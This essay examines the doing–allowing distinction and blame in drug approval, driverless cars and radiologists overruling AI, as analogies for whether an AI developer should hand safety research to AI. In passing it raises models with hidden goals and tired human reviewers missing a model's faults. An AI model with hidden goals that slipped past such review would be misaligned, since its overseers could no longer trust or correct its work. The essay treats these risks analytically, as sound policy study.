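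McGraw and colleagues also found that stressing an attack's likelihood influenced how people would spend an anti-terrorism budget beforehand, but not how much they blamed the government once they thought the attack had happened. In a pilot survey, most students wanted the government to balance the likelihood of attacks against their consequences, and almost none wanted it to concentrate on the attacks the public would blame it for. An official who did what the students asked could still expect them to blame her for an attack that had been very unlikely.

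Officials who want to avoid blame therefore try to prevent whichever harm people will notice and trace to them, which doesn't always favour inaction. In drug approval, that is usually harm from the drug. AIDS patients changed this by making themselves hard to overlook. On October 11, 1988, activists held a protest called Seize Control of the FDA, and two weeks later the agency announced a faster approval process for HIV drugs. The timing doesn't prove that the protest caused the change, though Viscusi and Zeckhauser treat the episode as the most dramatic example of patients' influence on the agency.

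An AI developer's incentives would likewise depend on which disasters people could trace to it. If it handed its safety research to a model that then caused a catastrophe, people would know to blame the developer. If a rival's model caused one that faster safety research might have prevented, few people would think of the developer. But if the developer's own model caused one because its human researchers had fallen behind, it could expect plenty of blame for not having used better tools. Fear of blame therefore gives the developer less reason to resist deferring to AI when the danger comes from its own models than when it comes from outside.

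Passing a decision to someone else is another way to avoid blame. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* describes an experiment by Mary Steffel and colleagues in which people imagined that they or their boss needed a hotel room. They were more likely to leave the choice to an office manager when the room was for the boss, especially when the only options were unappealing two-star hotels. If an AI system could take the office manager's place, the same motive would encourage people to hand decisions to it. An executive who dreads a hard safety decision may be glad to say that she followed the model's recommendation. That would help her only if others accepted the excuse, and the hotel experiment doesn't show whether they would.

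Accountability can also improve decisions, though Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck, in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of it don't. He said people think more self-critically when they expect to answer to an audience they respect, don't know that audience's views, and are under no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. A company could try to create these conditions by having outside reviewers question its managers before they commit to a handoff. But Tetlock warned of a big gap between the laboratory and government, where officials answer to several audiences at once and know a good deal about what each wants to hear.

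### Whether the distinction is a framing effect

Some philosophers have used loss aversion to challenge the doing–allowing distinction itself. They start from an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which respondents chose between two treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first plan would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the first plan. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first plan, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first plan.

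Both groups had the same choice, since 400 people die if 200 of the 600 live. The gamble also saves 200 on average. The wording changed the baseline against which people judged the outcomes. Describing the outcomes as lives saved implies that all 600 people would otherwise die, so each survivor is a gain. If the outcomes are described as deaths, the implied baseline is that everyone lives. Each death is then a loss, and people will gamble to avoid a certain loss.

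Tamara Horowitz and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used such results to argue against the distinction between doing and allowing harm. A person who is killed seems to suffer a loss, while a person whom nobody rescues seems only to miss a gain. If people mind losses more than missed gains, that alone could explain why killing strikes them as worse than letting die. If rewording a choice can make a loss look like a missed gain, an intuition that depends on the difference looks like poor evidence about morality.

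The disease experiment cannot establish this by itself, because it contains no choice between doing harm and allowing it. Both plans are treatments, and the disease causes all the deaths. To extend the result to the doing–allowing distinction, one has to show that people object to killing because they see it as a loss.

Frances Kamm offers a case that suggests otherwise. You are driving five healthy people to hospital for anti-venom because poisonous snakes will reach the town in a few hours and kill everyone who is unprotected. A healthy person is blocking the road, and you will arrive in time only if you drive over him. All six stand to lose the lives they now have, so either choice involves a loss, and stopping involves five times as much. It still seems wrong to drive over him.

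A critic could answer that the five would die without the driver's help, so reaching the hospital is a gain for them. This answer measures losses and gains against what would happen if the driver did not intervene, which Kamm herself thinks is normally the correct baseline for distinguishing doing from allowing. But on that baseline, "causing a loss" means nearly the same as "doing harm", and "withholding a gain" nearly the same as "allowing harm", so the critic has redescribed the distinction without discrediting it. He would still need to show that people's view of what would happen without the driver changes with the wording, and it is hard to see how it could in this case.

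In other cases it might. Camilla Colombo objects that Kamm's confidence about the baseline depends on already accepting a particular account of doing and allowing. She doesn't conclude that we should give up the distinction, since our intuitions could be generally trustworthy even if framing affects borderline cases. In later work she treats it as a useful rule of thumb for recognising when someone is especially responsible for a harm. She thinks the rule is reliable in standard cases but less so in cases that are unusual or leave out important details.

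Approving a drug is a less standard case of doing harm than running someone over, because we can accurately describe the official either as approving a drug that will kill 300 people or as continuing to ban one that would save 1,000. Handing safety research to an AI is less standard still. Fiona Woollard argues that how the doing–allowing distinction applies to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms and conventions that do not yet exist. A strong feeling that deferring to AI would do harm, while not deferring would only allow it, is therefore weaker evidence than the same feeling about a driver who runs someone over.

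Fiery Cushman and colleagues report experiments in which people's moral judgment of a behaviour affected whether they classified it as doing or allowing. Someone who already disapproves of AI doing safety research might therefore see handing that research to AI as doing harm, and then cite the distinction to support her disapproval.

### Whether a government can say that it only allowed a harm

Even if the distinction between doing and allowing is sound, a public official might not be able to rely on it. Sunstein and Vermeule (2005), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, argue that a government is a special kind of moral agent, for which the distinction between acts and omissions is misleading. Unlike private citizens, who can stay out of most things, a government is always choosing among policies for the people it governs, so whatever it permits is also its policy. If each execution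 deterred several murders, they argue, a state that abolished the death penalty could not excuse itself by saying that the murderers did the killing, and it might be morally obliged to execute people. They suspect that many people miss this partly because they neglect "statistical lives", the lives of people who can't be identified in advance. Patients waiting for a drug to be approved are neglected in the same way.

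Carol Steiker replied to Sunstein and Vermeule in the same issue of the *Stanford Law Review*, in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*. She calls the evidence for deterrence highly suspect, but her main objection is moral. Even if a government has special duties to prevent murder, she argues, failing to deter a murder is not equivalent to an execution, because an execution is a purposeful killing and a state that fails to deter a murder has no such purpose. *Killing in Good Conscience* objects that Sunstein and Vermeule's logic would justify other injustices by the state if they were expected to reduce killing.

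*Deontology, Political Morality, and the State* points out that a parallel argument would threaten the requirement of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. If courts demanded less proof, they would convict more innocent people, but they might also stop more murderers from killing again. The essay quotes the American judge John Harlan, who wrote in 1970 that the requirement rests on the belief that convicting an innocent man is far worse than letting a guilty one go free. According to an old legal maxim, it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. These harms aren't equal, so we can't get a value for *w* from the maxim. But a state that follows it takes more care over the harm it does than over the harm it fails to prevent, and hardly anyone calls that a bias.

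Sunstein and Vermeule therefore seem right that a government must count the harms it permits, but not that it must always give them the same weight as the harms it inflicts. Drug approval is a much better case for equal weight than execution. An official who approves a drug does not aim at the deaths from its side effects, so Steiker's main objection does not apply. The patients choose whether to take the drug and stand to benefit from it, unlike a prisoner whom the state kills to deter others. (Some will gain less than others, which is a reason for careful prescribing.)

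Refusing to approve a drug is hardly an omission. The law forbids companies to market a drug until the FDA approves it. There may be good reasons for that rule, but by enforcing it the government actively keeps the drug from patients who want it, rather than merely letting their disease take its course. Viscusi and Zeckhauser mention that the family of Abigail Burroughs, a cancer patient, tried and failed to get her an experimental drug. In 2007 a federal appeals court ruled that patients have no constitutional right to unapproved drugs.

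A private AI company has a stronger case than a government for invoking the distinction between doing and allowing, at least for outside dangers. It has no authority to forbid its rivals from training models carelessly, so it does not permit them to do so. If a rival's model causes a disaster, the company can truthfully say that the policy was not its own, but a government that chose not to regulate the rival cannot.

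The company's managers have much the same control that makes a government responsible for what it permits. They decide which models to train, how quickly, and who checks them. If their human researchers miss a dangerous fault in a model that the company then releases, the harm results from the managers' policy, just as it would if an AI had missed the fault. Keeping humans in charge is therefore also a decision for which the managers are responsible.

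But the company lacks a government's authority to decide for other people. The FDA acts under laws that citizens can change through their representatives, and patients can decline a drug that it approves. People outside an AI company have no such control over a handoff that might kill them, and they can't opt out of it. So even if a government should weigh the two harms equally, it does not follow that a company may impose a 4% risk of catastrophe on everyone because it estimates the risk of not deferring at 10%. That decision may belong to a public official, who would then be in the drug regulator's position and would have to answer for the harm that followed if she refused permission.

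## The public deciding how safe a driverless car must be

Pedestrians can't opt out of a city's decision to allow driverless cars, just as outsiders can't opt out of an AI company's handoff. Passengers defer to the car completely, since nobody is in the driver's seat to correct its mistakes. But nobody suspects the cars of having hidden goals, and their mistakes happen in public, so we can compare how safe people want the cars to be with how safe they have been.

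### The record so far

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It takes the human figures from police records for the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Both sets of figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault. The counts below follow from the differences Waymo publishes.

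| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 19 |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 5.6 |
| Any airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 5.5 |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 13 |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 7 |

The ratio of 19 is based on only three crashes, so the true ratio could plausibly be as low as 7 or as high as 90.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, checked part of this record in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles, and kept only the crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes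 in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors, because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon, has studied self-driving safety for decades. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he argues that it is unfair to compare a new robotaxi full of safety features with human drivers as a whole, including drunk drivers and people in 20-year-old cars. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the difference in safety, though. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than vehicles in general, and 90% fewer than recent models. Another problem, raised in the podcast episode *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with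 Phil Koopman* (2026), is that robotaxis drive many miles empty, with nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injuries.

The average driver may also be the wrong comparison if robotaxis mostly replace professionals. One report on New York concluded that robotaxis could cause more deaths and serious injuries than the city's existing for-hire cars. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says this is wrong. But Waymo concedes that nobody has published the data needed for a proper comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

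We can't tell from any of this how often the cars kill people. According to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, there were 1.19 road deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2024. At that rate we would expect about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven, though this is a rough guide because the national figure includes freeways and country roads. We would expect one or two from a fleet half as deadly, and either fleet could easily have either number by luck. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Koopman said the cars would need to drive a billion miles before anyone knew. Over that distance we would expect about 12 deaths at the national rate and 6 at half that rate, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have 6 or fewer only about 5% of the time. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in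 deaths alone.

Even deaths can be hard to interpret. In Dallas in August 2026, a man died after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). A comparison that ignores fault has to count this death even if no driver in the Waymo's place could have prevented it.

### Wanting a car four or five times as safe

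Before this record existed, surveys had found that people wanted driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) questioned 499 people in Tianjin, China. They varied the level of traffic risk across scenarios involving self-driving or human-driven cars and recorded what share of people found each level acceptable. They then compared the risks that equal shares of people accepted for the two kinds of car. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven cars to be tolerated as readily. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than that of existing traffic.

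This ratio looks like a weight *w* of four to five, since a public with that weight would demand it. But the ratio comes from comparing two curves, and nobody gave it as an answer when choosing between a safer car and more deaths.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, studied why people demand very high safety from driverless cars. They ran three studies with 4,566 people, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not adjust the analysis to suit the results. They traced the demand to algorithm aversion and to drivers' belief that they drive better than average, and found both hard to overcome.

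Neither of these is omission bias. Suppose average drivers have 100 crashes over some long distance, and a woman believes she would have only 40. Even if she counts a crash by the car as no worse than one of her own, she will want a car that has fewer than 40, which makes it more than 2.5 times as safe as average. If she holds out for fewer than 20, she is asking for a car more than five times as safe as average, but she is counting its crashes as only about twice as bad as her own. Some of that extra weight may be algorithm aversion, which we could test by offering her a human chauffeur with the same record as the car.

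A driver who believes she is safer than average may be right. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, treats this belief as an illusion that leads to deaths by slowing the adoption of safer cars. Although at most half of all drivers can be better than the median driver, most can be better than average if a few dangerous drivers raise the average crash rate enough. If nine drivers have one crash each and a tenth has 11, the average is two, and nine of the ten have half the average number of crashes. Waymo's benchmark is an average of this kind. A sober and attentive driver therefore has a good reason to ask for more than a car that beats the average before she gives up driving herself. She has much less reason to ask for it when she votes on whether to allow the cars in her city, because they would also replace some of the bad drivers who might hit her.

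Waymo's cars already meet the Tianjin standard for injuries, but not for all the crashes that people would report to the police, as counted by IIHS. The New Republic reports that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, nevertheless let Waymo's testing permit there expire. Such disputes also concern taxi drivers' jobs and who pays after a crash, so we can't infer a value of *w* from them.

### Blame for the machine and the person beside it

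People sometimes blame a machine more than a person for failing to act, which suggests that they don't object mainly to harm that a machine actively causes. In *Sacrifice one for the good of many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) described a runaway train that would kill four miners unless a repairman, or in other versions a repair robot, switched it to a track where it would kill one person. In two experiments with 316 people, participants blamed the man more for switching the train than for doing nothing. They expected the robot, more strongly than the man, to switch the train, and blamed it more than the man when it did not. Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, found parallel patterns of blame in the United States and Japan.

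So people seem to apply the rule against doing harm less strictly to a robot than to a person. They might still refuse to trust a robot, since someone can want a car that would minimise deaths in an emergency but not want to ride in it. But these results make it harder to explain the demand for very safe cars by saying that people are especially horrified when machines cause harm.

Robotaxis face a practical version of the robot's choice, because they usually stop when they don't know what to do. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Where the Waymo may have been partly responsible, it had nearly always been too cautious. One Waymo not equipped for freeways drove onto one by mistake and stopped in the right lane,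 just past an entrance ramp. Two minutes later, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. In Arizona, a Waymo ran over the foot of a teenager who had climbed out while it was moving, then stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes.

A car that stops on a freeway puts an obstacle there, even though stopping may look like doing nothing. But moving can be worse. In 2023 a driverless car from Cruise ended up on top of a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Engineers who concluded from that crash that a car should stay where it stopped would have made the Arizona accident worse.

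People can also blame a driverless car for stopping, even when it hurts no one. When a power failure darkened traffic signals across a third of San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymos stopped at intersections and waited for remote staff to confirm they could go. A city supervisor called for a hearing. Slotkin points out that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections without a crash, and that about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes with human drivers. The criticism had some merit, since stalled cars can block an ambulance, but it also fits the finding that people expect a machine to act.

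People judge differently again when a person and a machine share control of a car. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked participants to assign blame for crashes in which such a car killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two drivers made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, they blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will therefore be too lenient with faulty automation, and suggest that national laws may have to set the standard.

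A company that keeps a person at the wheel may thus escape some of the blame for its software without making anyone safer. IIHS notes that drivers stop paying attention because supervising a partly automated car is monotonous, and that many trust the system too much. In one of the crashes Understanding AI describes, a May Mobility safety driver fell asleep with his hand on the steering wheel. The weight of his hand kept the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant. An AI company that relies on a tired reviewer to approve a model's work could make the same mistake, and the reviewer could get the blame.

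### Risk that moves to somebody else

Some reluctance to accept a safer fleet is justified. Koopman imagines a world in which every car is driverless and American road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all the victims are children in school crossings, hit by speeding cars that ran red lights. He doesn't expect this to happen, but he argues that people would be right to object despite the lower total.

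Demanding a higher ratio would not solve this problem, as a less extreme example shows. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city, 20 of them pedestrians, and the public will accept a driverless fleet only if it is at least four times as safe.

| | Killed in cars | Killed on foot | Total | Public's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 80 | 20 | 100 | |
| Fleet A | 40 | 10 | 50 | Rejects |
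| Fleet B | 1 | 23 | 24 | Accepts |

Fleet A halves the risk for everyone, so nobody on the road has a complaint against it. It resembles the vaccine that halves a child's chance of dying. Fleet B makes walking more dangerous so that people in cars can be safer, and pedestrians who don't ride gain nothing. People who both ride and walk are much safer overall, but Koopman worries about those who can't afford to ride. Their objection is like that of the patient whom a surgeon kills to save five others, but it is much weaker because nobody has singled them out and their risk rises only slightly.

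Koopman concludes that a fleet's safety should not be judged by a single score. He proposes several minimum conditions and considers a fleet unacceptable if it fails any of them. One is that the fleet harms people no more often overall than comparable human-driven vehicles. Another is that it does not substantially raise the risk to any identifiable group of road users. This second condition includes much of what is reasonable in the doing–allowing distinction, since it protects people from being put at greater risk for somebody else's benefit. Fleet A meets this condition and would be allowed on the road.

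So far, Waymo's injury figures show no such shift. Its cars have injured people less often than human drivers do, and the relative difference is even larger for pedestrians. But a danger may not appear in injury figures until somebody gets hurt. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found that Waymo's cars had driven past school buses that were stopped with red lights flashing, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled its software to correct this. On 6 November 2026 the agency began examining whether the correction had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said the new software was fully in place. Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions. A parent who objects to these cars near a school isn't making a statistical error, even if the cars are safer on average.

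The figures also omit some of the harm a stopped car can cause to others. Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its vehicle, so it would not count the pickup truck that fell from the freeway. Police data on human drivers have the same gap, but a robotaxi may stop in strange places more often than a person would.

Consent raises a further difficulty. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* presents the objection that a drug company could not excuse a death in a cancer drug trial by saying that people die of cancer anyway. Pedestrians, unlike patients in a trial, have not even agreed to take part. The objection is strong when a fleet is unproven or makes walking more dangerous. It weakens once there is good evidence that the cars lower a pedestrian's own risk, because keeping them off the road then exposes her to more dangerous drivers, also without her consent.

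### The cost of waiting

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a study from the research institute RAND, modelled American road deaths under three policies, which allowed driverless cars onto the market once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. A car that is 75% safer has a quarter of the crashes, so the middle policy is close to what the people in Tianjin wanted. The study varied its assumptions about how fast the cars would spread and improve. In the short term, the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones under nearly all of these assumptions, in some cases hundreds of thousands more. In the long term, it saved more lives under all of them, in many cases over half a million more.

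Early cars save some people immediately and can keep improving while in use. A public that insists on 75% loses the chance to save those people, and would save more lives overall only if waiting led to much better cars later.

Totals this large depend on driverless cars replacing much of human driving. The New Republic puts the number of robotaxis in the United States at fewer than 4,000, among 285 million registered vehicles. At that scale, very few people die because a city waits a year for better evidence. Allowing cars that are barely safer than human drivers could also backfire if a gruesome crash turned people against them. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the accident in San Francisco, and General Motors has since given up on robotaxis.

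A good record with a small fleet may not carry over to a large one, either. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but thousands of cars with the same software can fail together. In April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go suddenly stopped all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Koopman adds that any software update can make past results a poor guide. These are reasons to think the expected harm from deferring is higher than the record suggests. They would justify some margin of safety even for someone with a *w* of 1, and the margin should shrink as evidence comes in.

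Koopman and RAND disagree less than one might expect. Koopman says that cars that are at least as safe overall as human drivers, and that meet his other conditions, should not be held back until their average improves. On either view, it is a mistake to require a car to be four or five times as safe as a human driver only because a machine is driving. A city can insist that no group of road users becomes less safe, start with a small fleet, and take it off the road when something goes wrong. Waymo suspended its service in San Antonio after a flood swept away one of its cars. An AI company can use the same method only for safety work where mistakes are small and come to light quickly, not for handing all safety work over to AI.

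## A radiologist who overrules an AI warning

People who are wary of doing harm can usually protect themselves by holding back. A parent can refuse a vaccine, and a city can ban driverless cars. A radiologist who reads scans with an AI system can't protect himself this way. If he rejects the AI's warning of a problem, a human has still made the decision, but he may have to explain it to a jury.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes an experiment on such cases that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. They asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist. He had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or lung cancer in a patient who died after a delay in treatment. Versions of each case differed in whether he had used an AI system and what it had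 found. The table gives the share of participants who found him liable.

| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI had flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| He used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI had missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |

Within each case, the radiologist's mistake and the patient's injury were the same. Rejecting a correct AI warning raised the share of people who found him liable by 16.6 percentage points for the bleed and 13.5 for the cancer. An AI that made the same mistake as he did did little to reduce that share, since the differences between the bottom two rows are small enough to be chance.

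The doing–allowing distinction doesn't explain this pattern. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a later preprint from the same team, says that the patient in the bleed case received the drug t-PA after the radiologist found no bleeding. The drug dissolves clots, so it helps if a clot caused the stroke and is dangerous if the brain is bleeding. Overruling a true warning therefore led to a harmful treatment, whereas obeying a false one would have kept the drug from a patient who needed it. In the lung cancer case, overruling a true warning instead lets the disease progress, and obeying a false one can lead to a needless operation. The two cases differ in other ways too, but rejecting the warning added about as much blame in both.

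### What a warning is worth

It may be fair to blame the radiologist more when he had a warning, because he had better evidence than a colleague with no AI. How much better depends on how often the AI is wrong. Bernstein suspects many people think of AI as magic that never errs. When he and his colleagues told participants how often the system raised false alarms, the share who found the radiologist liable for the flagged bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%, lower than the share for a radiologist with no AI.

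Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and that the AI flags 45 of those 50 along with 95 of the 950 healthy scans. About two thirds of its 140 flags are then false. A juror who hears only that the AI flagged this scan and that there was a bleed will probably think the warning was much stronger than it was.

But the false-alarm rate can also lead jurors to excuse too much. A radiologist who rejected all 140 flags without looking would be right about two times out of three, but would miss 45 bleeds. A scan has a 5% chance of showing a bleed before the AI reads it, and a flag raises that to 32%. That is a strong reason to look again, even though most flags are false. Jurors need to know both the error rate and what the radiologist did about the warning.

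In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that people should treat the verdict of a reliable AI as a weighty reason to combine with their own, not as a replacement for them. They may decline to defer if the question lies outside the area where the AI has proved reliable, if the AI has a record of bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees with it, or if they know something that it probably didn't take into account. Otherwise, he thinks, they should defer. By this standard, a radiologist can reasonably reject a flag on a blurred image if he knows that the system often mistakes a blurred image for a bleed, but not if he merely feels confident.

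Bernstein's team also tested whether jurors judge a radiologist differently if he reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes their 2026 experiment, in which 282 mock jurors read about the same bleed, which the AI flagged and the radiologist missed. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 106 of 142 jurors (75%) thought he had failed in his duty of care. When he read it both before and after seeing the flag, 74 of 140 (53%) thought so. With samples of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 percentage points.

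AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single read after the AI's may look like passive deference to the machine. That explanation fits poorly here, because the radiologist had overruled the AI. Jurors may have been more lenient toward a radiologist who read twice simply because they thought it was more careful, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of readings from that of their order. Lange's standard suggests a better justification for their leniency. An opinion that the radiologist forms before he sees the AI's is independent evidence, so his disagreement with the machine carries more weight. The patient suffered the same brain damage whether the radiologist read once or twice. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a second reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses something.

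### Equal harm from following the advice

Neither experiment includes a doctor who harms a patient by acting on an AI's false alarm. The closest case is the radiologist who missed the bleed when the AI missed it too. But he received no warning, so he differs from the radiologist who overruled one in more than whether he agreed with the AI. To learn whether people judge harm from deferring to an AI more harshly than harm from refusing to defer, researchers need to compare doctors who do the same thing to a patient, some following the AI's advice and others going against it.

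*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment that used a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital routinely uses an approved AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommends either the standard dose or one five times as high, and her doctor either follows the advice or gives the other dose. The treatment harms her in every version. About 1,350 American adults each read one version and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

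In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Americans and Germans. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American courts leave the question to a lay jury. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

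| Who judged, and when | Standard dose, followed AI | Standard dose, overruled AI | High dose, followed AI | High dose, overruled AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In every group, and for both doses, people thought the doctor more reasonable if he had followed the AI. In 2020, following the AI raised his rating by 1.22 points whichever dose he gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. The effect of following the AI was much smaller in the later samples. For the German public it was close to zero when the doctor gave the high dose, and for German doctors judging the standard dose it could be due to chance.

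Tobia and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, between accepting and rejecting the AI's advice once the doctor has received it. If the AI recommends the standard dose, accepting is clearly safer for him, because the advice matches ordinary practice. If it recommends the high dose, he must depart from either the advice or ordinary practice. In that case, accepting was slightly better for him in 2020, while Tacconelli and colleagues found no meaningful difference. Legal scholars had expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, but neither experiment supports that expectation.

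These results suggest a weight *w* below 1, since people judged a harm from deferring less severely than an equal harm from not deferring. They don't show that omission bias has reversed, because the doctor chooses and gives a dose in every version and never has the option of doing nothing. The doctor could also have questioned the recommendation before following it, which makes this a mild form of deference. None of these studies combined the two issues by comparing a needless operation after a false alarm with an equally bad injury after an ignored warning.

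Part of the difference may also be reasonable. Whenever a doctor in these stories rejected the AI's advice, the advice turned out to be better than his own decision. People who know this will find it hard to imagine how the choice looked beforehand. A doctor who overrules a reliable adviser also owes more explanation than one who agrees with it. Real jurors would hear experts argue over whether he had good grounds for overruling it.

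### A doctor who fears the jury

Whatever the jurors' reasons, a doctor who expects such verdicts has an incentive to defer to the AI too much. Suppose juries find doctors liable for 75% of the harms that follow from overruling an AI, and for 50% of equal harms that follow from obeying it. (These figures are close to Bernstein's for the bleed, though his experiment made a slightly different comparison.) A doctor who cared only about liability would act as if *w* were 50/75, or two thirds. If overruling the AI carried a 4% chance of serious harm, he would obey it whenever obeying carried less than a 6% chance of the same harm.

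That is the reverse of the drug official's fear of blame, and it is no better for the patient. As in the vaccination case, the patient bears both risks and would want the smaller one. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology studies, told Penn State that radiologists face pressure not to disagree with AI because a wrong disagreement will count against them. This caution leads to needless scans, anxiety and expense for patients.

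The pressure would matter less if doctors thought mainly about how likely harm was. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is very confident that the AI's advice would injure a patient should reject it, even though a jury would treat him more leniently for following it. In the example above, he would reject the advice only if following it were more than one and a half times as risky as rejecting it.

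### Following the machine and still getting the blame

Deferring to an AI doesn't free a person from blame altogether. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery asked 130 people about a judge who sets bail with the help of an expert adviser. The adviser, an AI in one version and a human in the other, recommended $40,000 for a young Black man when $5,000 would have been more usual, and the judge agreed. The man could not pay and spent a long time in jail before the case against him collapsed. Researchers who later audited the court suspected racial bias.

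Participants divided the fault on a scale from 0 (all the judge's) to 100 (all the adviser's). The average was 47 when the adviser was human and 38 when it was an AI. In a smaller experiment, 30 people read about crashes that happened after an AI told the driver of a partly automated car to take over. They mostly blamed the driver, putting the fault at 13 on a similar scale. The result barely changed when they divided the fault between the driver and the AI's developers or company instead of the AI.

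Avery thinks that people look for someone capable of moral choice and settle on the nearest human. His participants rated the AI's moral capacity at 18 out of 100, compared with 63 for the judge. But a scale that divides the fault can't show whether they blamed the judge more or thought that a machine cannot be at fault. He also found a remedy, which was to explain how badly people perform when they take over a decision from a machine. In another group that was given this explanation, the average rose from 38 to 49.

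These findings are compatible with those of Tobia and colleagues, because Avery had no version in which the judge rejected the AI's advice. A judge could get more blame for following a machine than for following a human expert, but still less than for overruling the machine.

People may judge hospitals differently from their doctors. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that people held a hospital more responsible for an injury, and said they would be more likely to complain or take legal action, when AI was involved than when a doctor had acted alone. Their reaction was milder when the doctor had worked interactively with the AI.

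This result may differ from those of the other studies because the hospital chose to bring the AI in, whereas the doctor in Tobia's study worked where it was already routine. People may object both to introducing a machine and to ignoring one that is already there. An AI company considering its first handoff of safety work would be more like the hospital.

### Handing a moral choice to an AI

The hotel experiment in the drug-approval case left open whether people would use an AI to escape an unwelcome decision. Hüholt and Szech (2026) tested this in *Trusting machines with morality*, which reports two experiments with 5,639 participants. Each person had to choose between two real charities. If they did nothing for 20 seconds, $5 would buy a mosquito net for one child. If they stepped in, $7 would buy vitamin A for seven children instead. Before choosing, some could hand the decision to an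 AI and others could hand it to another participant. Those who handed it over would never learn the outcome.

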